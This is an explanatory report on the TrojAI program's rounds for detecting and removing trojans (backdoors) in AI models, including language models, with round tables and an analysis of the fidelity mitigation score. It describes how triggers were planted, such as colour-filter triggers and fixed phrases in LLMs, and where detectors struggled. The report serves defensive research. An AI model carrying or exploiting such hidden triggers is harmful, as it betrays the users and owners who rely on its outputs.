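The 2019 plan scheduled TrojAI for 24 months but did not fix the number of stages. The U.S. Army Research Office expected the whole performer team to move from one stage to the next together, and the program's managers would set each stage's details based on what the detectors could do by then.

### The planned stages

The first stage was the easiest. A single trigger would make a trojaned model give the same wrong answer for images of every class. The trigger would be a single-color polygon with at most 12 sides, covering 2% to 25% of the object. The testers would also reveal which triggers the example models contained.

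The managers could then make the problem harder in several ways:

- publish fewer example models, or stop revealing their triggers
- make trojans rarer, for example 2% of the models instead of half
- test 1,000 models instead of 100 in the same 24 hours, which cuts the time for each from about 15 minutes to 1.5
- use AIs that recognize more classes, and supply fewer ordinary images of each class
- aim trojans at particular classes, with several in one model
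- vary the triggers more, with complex shapes and several colors
- plant trojans by other methods, such as editing the weights
- move on to audio and text, and eventually to question answering or game playing

The announcement's six sample stages combine these changes:

| Stage | Example models | Test models | Classes | Ordinary inputs per class | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 (50% trojaned) | 100 (50%) | 5 | 100 | Images |
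| 2 | 1,000 (2%) | 1,000 (2%) | 5 | 2 | Images |
| 3 | 3 (none) | 1,000 (50%) | 5 | 1 | Images |
| 4 | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) | 10 | 1, or 0 for some classes | Not given |
| 5 | 1,000 (2%) | 1,000 (2%) | 5 | 5 | Audio |
| 6 | 1,000 (2%) | 1,000 (2%) | 5 | 5 | Text |

Stage 3 most closely matches a real buyer's situation. It provides three example models, all clean, so a detector could not learn from labeled trojans what a trojaned model looks like.

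### The rounds that took place

The testers held 27 rounds. The table follows the order in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*, with model counts from Reese and colleagues. The totals include holdout models. The dates come from the rounds' official names and can be a month or two off. Round 3, for example, opened in October 2020 but has December in its name.

| Date | Task | Training | Test | Total |
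|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Aug 2020 | Image classification | 1,104 | 144 | 1,392 |
| Dec 2020 | Image classification | 1,008 | 288 | 1,584 |
| Feb 2021 | Image classification | 1,007 | 288 | 1,583 |
| Mar 2021 | Text: sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 2,664 |
| Apr 2021 | Text: sentiment | 48 | 480 | 1,008 |
| May 2021 | Text: finding names | 192 | 384 | 960 |
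| Sep 2021 | Text: question answering | 120 | 360 | 840 |
| Jan 2022 | Text: "summary" round | 210 | 420 | 1,050 |
| Jul 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 144 | 432 |
| Sep 2022 | Image classification | 288 | 216 | 720 |
| Dec 2022 | Malware in PDF files | 120 | 120 | 360 |
| Feb 2023 | Object detection | 121 | 185 | 486 |
| Jul 2023 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 238 | 714 |
| Aug 2023 | Text: question answering | 120 | 240 | 360 |
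| Aug 2023 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 296 | 814 |
| Nov 2023 | Malware in Android apps | 120 | 120 | 360 |
| Feb 2024 | Network traffic | 48 | 48 | 144 |
| Mar 2024 | Network traffic | 384 | 48 | 480 |
| Apr 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Jun 2024 | Mitigation: image classification | 287 | 24 | 311 |
| Aug 2024 | Malware in Windows programs | 120 | 462 | 1,044 |
| Sep 2024 | Reinforcement learning | 48 | 48 | 144 |
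| Oct 2024 | Reinforcement learning | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| Oct 2024 | Mitigation: large language models | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| Oct 2024 | Large language models | 11 | 136 | 147 |
| Dec 2024 | Cybersecurity: Git | 60 | 60 | 180 |

The first nine rounds, up to January 2022, account for 12,281 models, nearly two-thirds of the total, and the other 18 rounds account for the remaining 6,983.

Round 1 was almost exactly the planned stage 1. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, its models recognized invented traffic signs pasted onto road scenes. The testers varied the type of network, the size of the trigger and the share of poisoned training images to see which made trojans harder to detect. None had a clear effect on the scores, so using a smaller trigger, one obvious way to make a round harder, would not have worked at that point.

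The program also carried out much of the rest of the plan. It added text classification in early 2021, question answering that September, and game playing in July 2023, when the testers began to use agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Triggers also became more varied. Some worked only on one class or in one part of the object. Others were color filters over the whole image, which the testers called "Instagram triggers", and these caused trouble for detectors that looked for a small patch. Detectors lost another advantage with text, because software can adjust an image's pixels gradually to see how a model's answer changes, but in text it has to swap whole words or word fragments.

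The 2019 announcement did not mention malware, network traffic or large language models. The language models became practical to study only in February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, one of the first whose weights researchers could obtain.

No round covered audio, although sample stage 5 did, and Reese and colleagues list it among the gaps left for future work. The testers also didn't make trojans rare. They don't explain why, but the size of the test sets may be part of the reason. The largest had 504 models, half the number planned for most stages, so a 2% trojan rate would have meant only ten trojaned models. In the April 2024 language-model round, 2% of the test set would have been less than one model.

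### Whether rounds waited for their targets

Round 1 followed the planned rule that performers had to meet one stage's target before the next could begin. On August 3, 2020, TrojAI's testing team declared round 1 complete because submissions had met the target, and began setting up round 2. The target had been slightly harder to meet than intended because of a software bug. Two of the 100 test models were labeled "trojaned" but contained no trigger, so a detector lost points for correctly rating them clean.

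It is less clear whether round 2 met its target. Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, attributed the move to round 3 to "current progress" and concerns about false positives in the round 2 data, but did not say the target had been met. Four days earlier, the joint Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team had submitted a detector that met the target of 0.347 on the test set, scoring 0.32, but missed it on the holdout set, scoring 0.38. Round 3 repeated round 2 with adversarial training added to the models, which was not the step up that had been planned. The testers also raised the time limit because the test set had doubled to 288 models.

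The same team's detectors met the target on both sets in rounds 3 and 4, so the program could have been following the rule until then. But the opening notices for the next rounds no longer mention the rule. *Round5 is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2021) announced the switch to text, and *Round7 is Live on the Leaderboard* (TrojAI, 2021) announced the round on finding names, both without mentioning a target.

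By 2023, performers were working on several problems at once rather than moving together from one to the next. A question-answering round opened on August 23 that year (Majurski, 2023, *nlp-question-answering-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*), and a reinforcement-learning round followed two days later.

The rounds did not get steadily harder, at least for one detector. The International Computer Science Institute's detector, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on the PDF malware round, 0.75 on the object-detection round after it, and 0.99 again on the first reinforcement-learning round. Other methods may have had difficulty with different rounds, but these results suggest that the later rounds were meant more to cover different kinds of AI than to increase in difficulty.

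Dropping the rule meant that one hard problem could no longer delay everything else. But the program also lost its built-in check on whether the performers had solved a problem before it moved on.

### The 2022 extension

The public explanation for the extension is short. IARPA wrote in 2024 that it had expanded the program "to continue the work". According to Reese and colleagues, the second phase aimed to extend detection to many more kinds of AI and to start on mitigation.

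The main argument for mitigation is that large models are expensive, so an organization that finds a trojan in one may not be willing to throw the model away. Reese and colleagues also cite research by Goldwasser and others, published during the program, as evidence that mitigation could be practical even where perfect detection is not. In principle, an owner could clean every model without first working out which ones are trojaned.

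But cleaning nearly always makes the model somewhat worse at its normal job, with no benefit if there was no trojan. If there was one, the owner can't be sure that it's gone.

The performers tried three approaches. The first rejects inputs that seem to contain a trigger, and the second is meant to remove the trigger from the input. The third changes the model, for example by retraining it, removing some of its neurons, or using it to train a new model, ideally one without the trojan (distillation). Reese told SIGNAL Media that distilling a large model into a smaller one was a fairly reliable way to remove some triggers.

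Mitigation was an aim from 2022, but the testers did not hold a mitigation round until June 2024, six months before the performers finished. Testing in the second phase was still mostly about detection. Only two of the 18 rounds after January 2022 tested mitigation, and they used 334 models in total.

### Why the training sets shrank

Performers had 1,000 training models in June 2020, 12 in the April 2024 language-model round and two in the October 2024 mitigation round. The decline had at least two causes and does not simply reflect a steady increase in difficulty.

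Sometimes the testers clearly made the task harder on purpose. Between March and April 2021, the training set for sentiment classification (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) fell from 1,656 models to 48. Cost can't explain the drop, because the testers built 960 hidden models for the April round and had another 2,106 left over. In August 2023, *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* (Majurski, 2023) announced that performers would start with a single example model and get more once their scores stopped improving. That training set eventually reached 222 models.

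Cost mattered much more with large language models. The 24 models in the April 2024 round took up 305 gigabytes, or nearly 13 gigabytes each, while the average model from June 2020 took up about 0.1 gigabytes. The three language-model rounds contain 1% of the program's models but a quarter of its data. File size is a crude measure of what a model costs to make, but the difference is large enough to explain why there were so few large language models.

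Both causes affected the October 2024 detection round. The testers managed to produce 147 language models, which averaged only about 2 gigabytes. They put 136 in the test set and gave the performers the other 11.

The mitigation round supplied two training models, one clean and one trojaned. A detector needs many labeled examples to learn how trojaned and clean models differ, but mitigation software may need only a model or two to check that it runs.

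A small training set did not always make a round hard. Several detectors got perfect scores in April 2024, and the way the testers had planted the trojans probably helped. They had trained the models on fixed trigger phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". A trojaned model would complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury", which made the trigger easy to find. The testers later changed their method so that the trigger altered the meaning of the answer instead of producing a fixed reply.

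### Fidelity, the mitigation score

To score mitigation, the testers needed to know how much of the attack was left and how much damage the cleaning had done. Their main measure, fidelity, multiplies two fractions:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of accuracy kept)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that cleaning reduces attack success from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy from 0.60 to 0.57. It has removed 80% of the attack success (0.76 of the original 0.95) and kept 95% of the accuracy, so fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A perfect result is 1, and software that does nothing should get 0. The cleaning in this example is fairly successful, but the trigger still works about one time in five.

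For language models, the testers measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes the round's 21 test models, which were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion). The testers aimed for trojans that worked about 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. The performers' software had an hour of computing time per model and had no access to the prompts the testers would use afterward.

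The final report includes a snapshot of the leaderboard with submissions up to December 23, 2024. These are four of its seven entries:

| Submission | Attack success left | MMLU | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best submission | 66% | 58% | 0.520 |
| SRI team | 59% | 52% | 0.507 |
| NIST's sample software | 76% | 59% | 0.455 |
| SRI team with Stony Brook | 41% | 25% | 0.298 |

The fidelity scores are higher than the formula seems to allow. The best submission left attack success at 66%. Even if every trojan had worked 100% of the time at the start, this would be a reduction of only 34%, so fidelity should be at most about 0.34.

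The most likely explanation is that the average includes clean models. The leaderboard gives separate MMLU averages for trojaned and clean models, and these imply that 12 of the 21 models were trojaned and nine were clean. A clean model has no attack to remove. If the testers counted each clean model as a complete success, that would roughly explain all four scores, but software that changed nothing would also score around 0.43.

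If so, 0.52 is a weak result. Assuming the three levels of attack success were equally common, the trojans initially worked about 75% of the time, and the best submission removed roughly an eighth of that success. NIST's sample software removed essentially none. The SRI team removed about a fifth, but its models lost around seven points on MMLU.

The last row of the table points to another problem. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The cleaning had apparently ruined these models, yet they had kept more than 40% of their accuracy according to the formula. Anyone reusing fidelity could first subtract the score for guessing, leave clean models out of the average, and publish the remaining attack success alongside fidelity.

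Reese and colleagues are more positive about mitigation overall. They describe two ways of correcting a model as promising, Selective Amnesia and a method based on "neural collapse", and write that both seemed to do well on fidelity. They may have meant the image round, since the language-model scores offer little support for this. They also write that removing a trojan completely without harming the model is still unsolved.

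### How long it lasted and what it produced

The performers were submitting detectors by July 2020 and finished in December 2024, so the research lasted about four and a half to five years, more than twice the planned 24 months. Reese and colleagues round this to "four years of the program."

The testers kept working after the performers stopped. In 2025, SIGNAL Media reported that they were still finishing and that the program should wrap up in the coming weeks. At that point it was uncertain whether the final report would be made public. The report is dated January 2026, about a year after the last round.

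The main product is a collection of 19,264 models, which takes up about 3.3 terabytes. NIST published the training sets while the rounds were running and the hidden sets afterward, so other researchers can now test their detectors on the same models. NIST also released the leftover models.

Reese told SIGNAL Media that the performers and testers had produced just over 150 publications. That count measures activity more than results. Reese also said that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of the program, had used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement-learning models. IARPA had hoped for such outside use when it made the data public.

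By the end of the program, AI had advanced beyond the problems TrojAI started with. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI had not dealt with larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents, and that it felt as if the program was "ending too soon". They add that other DARPA and IARPA programs, which they don't name, were looking to continue the work.
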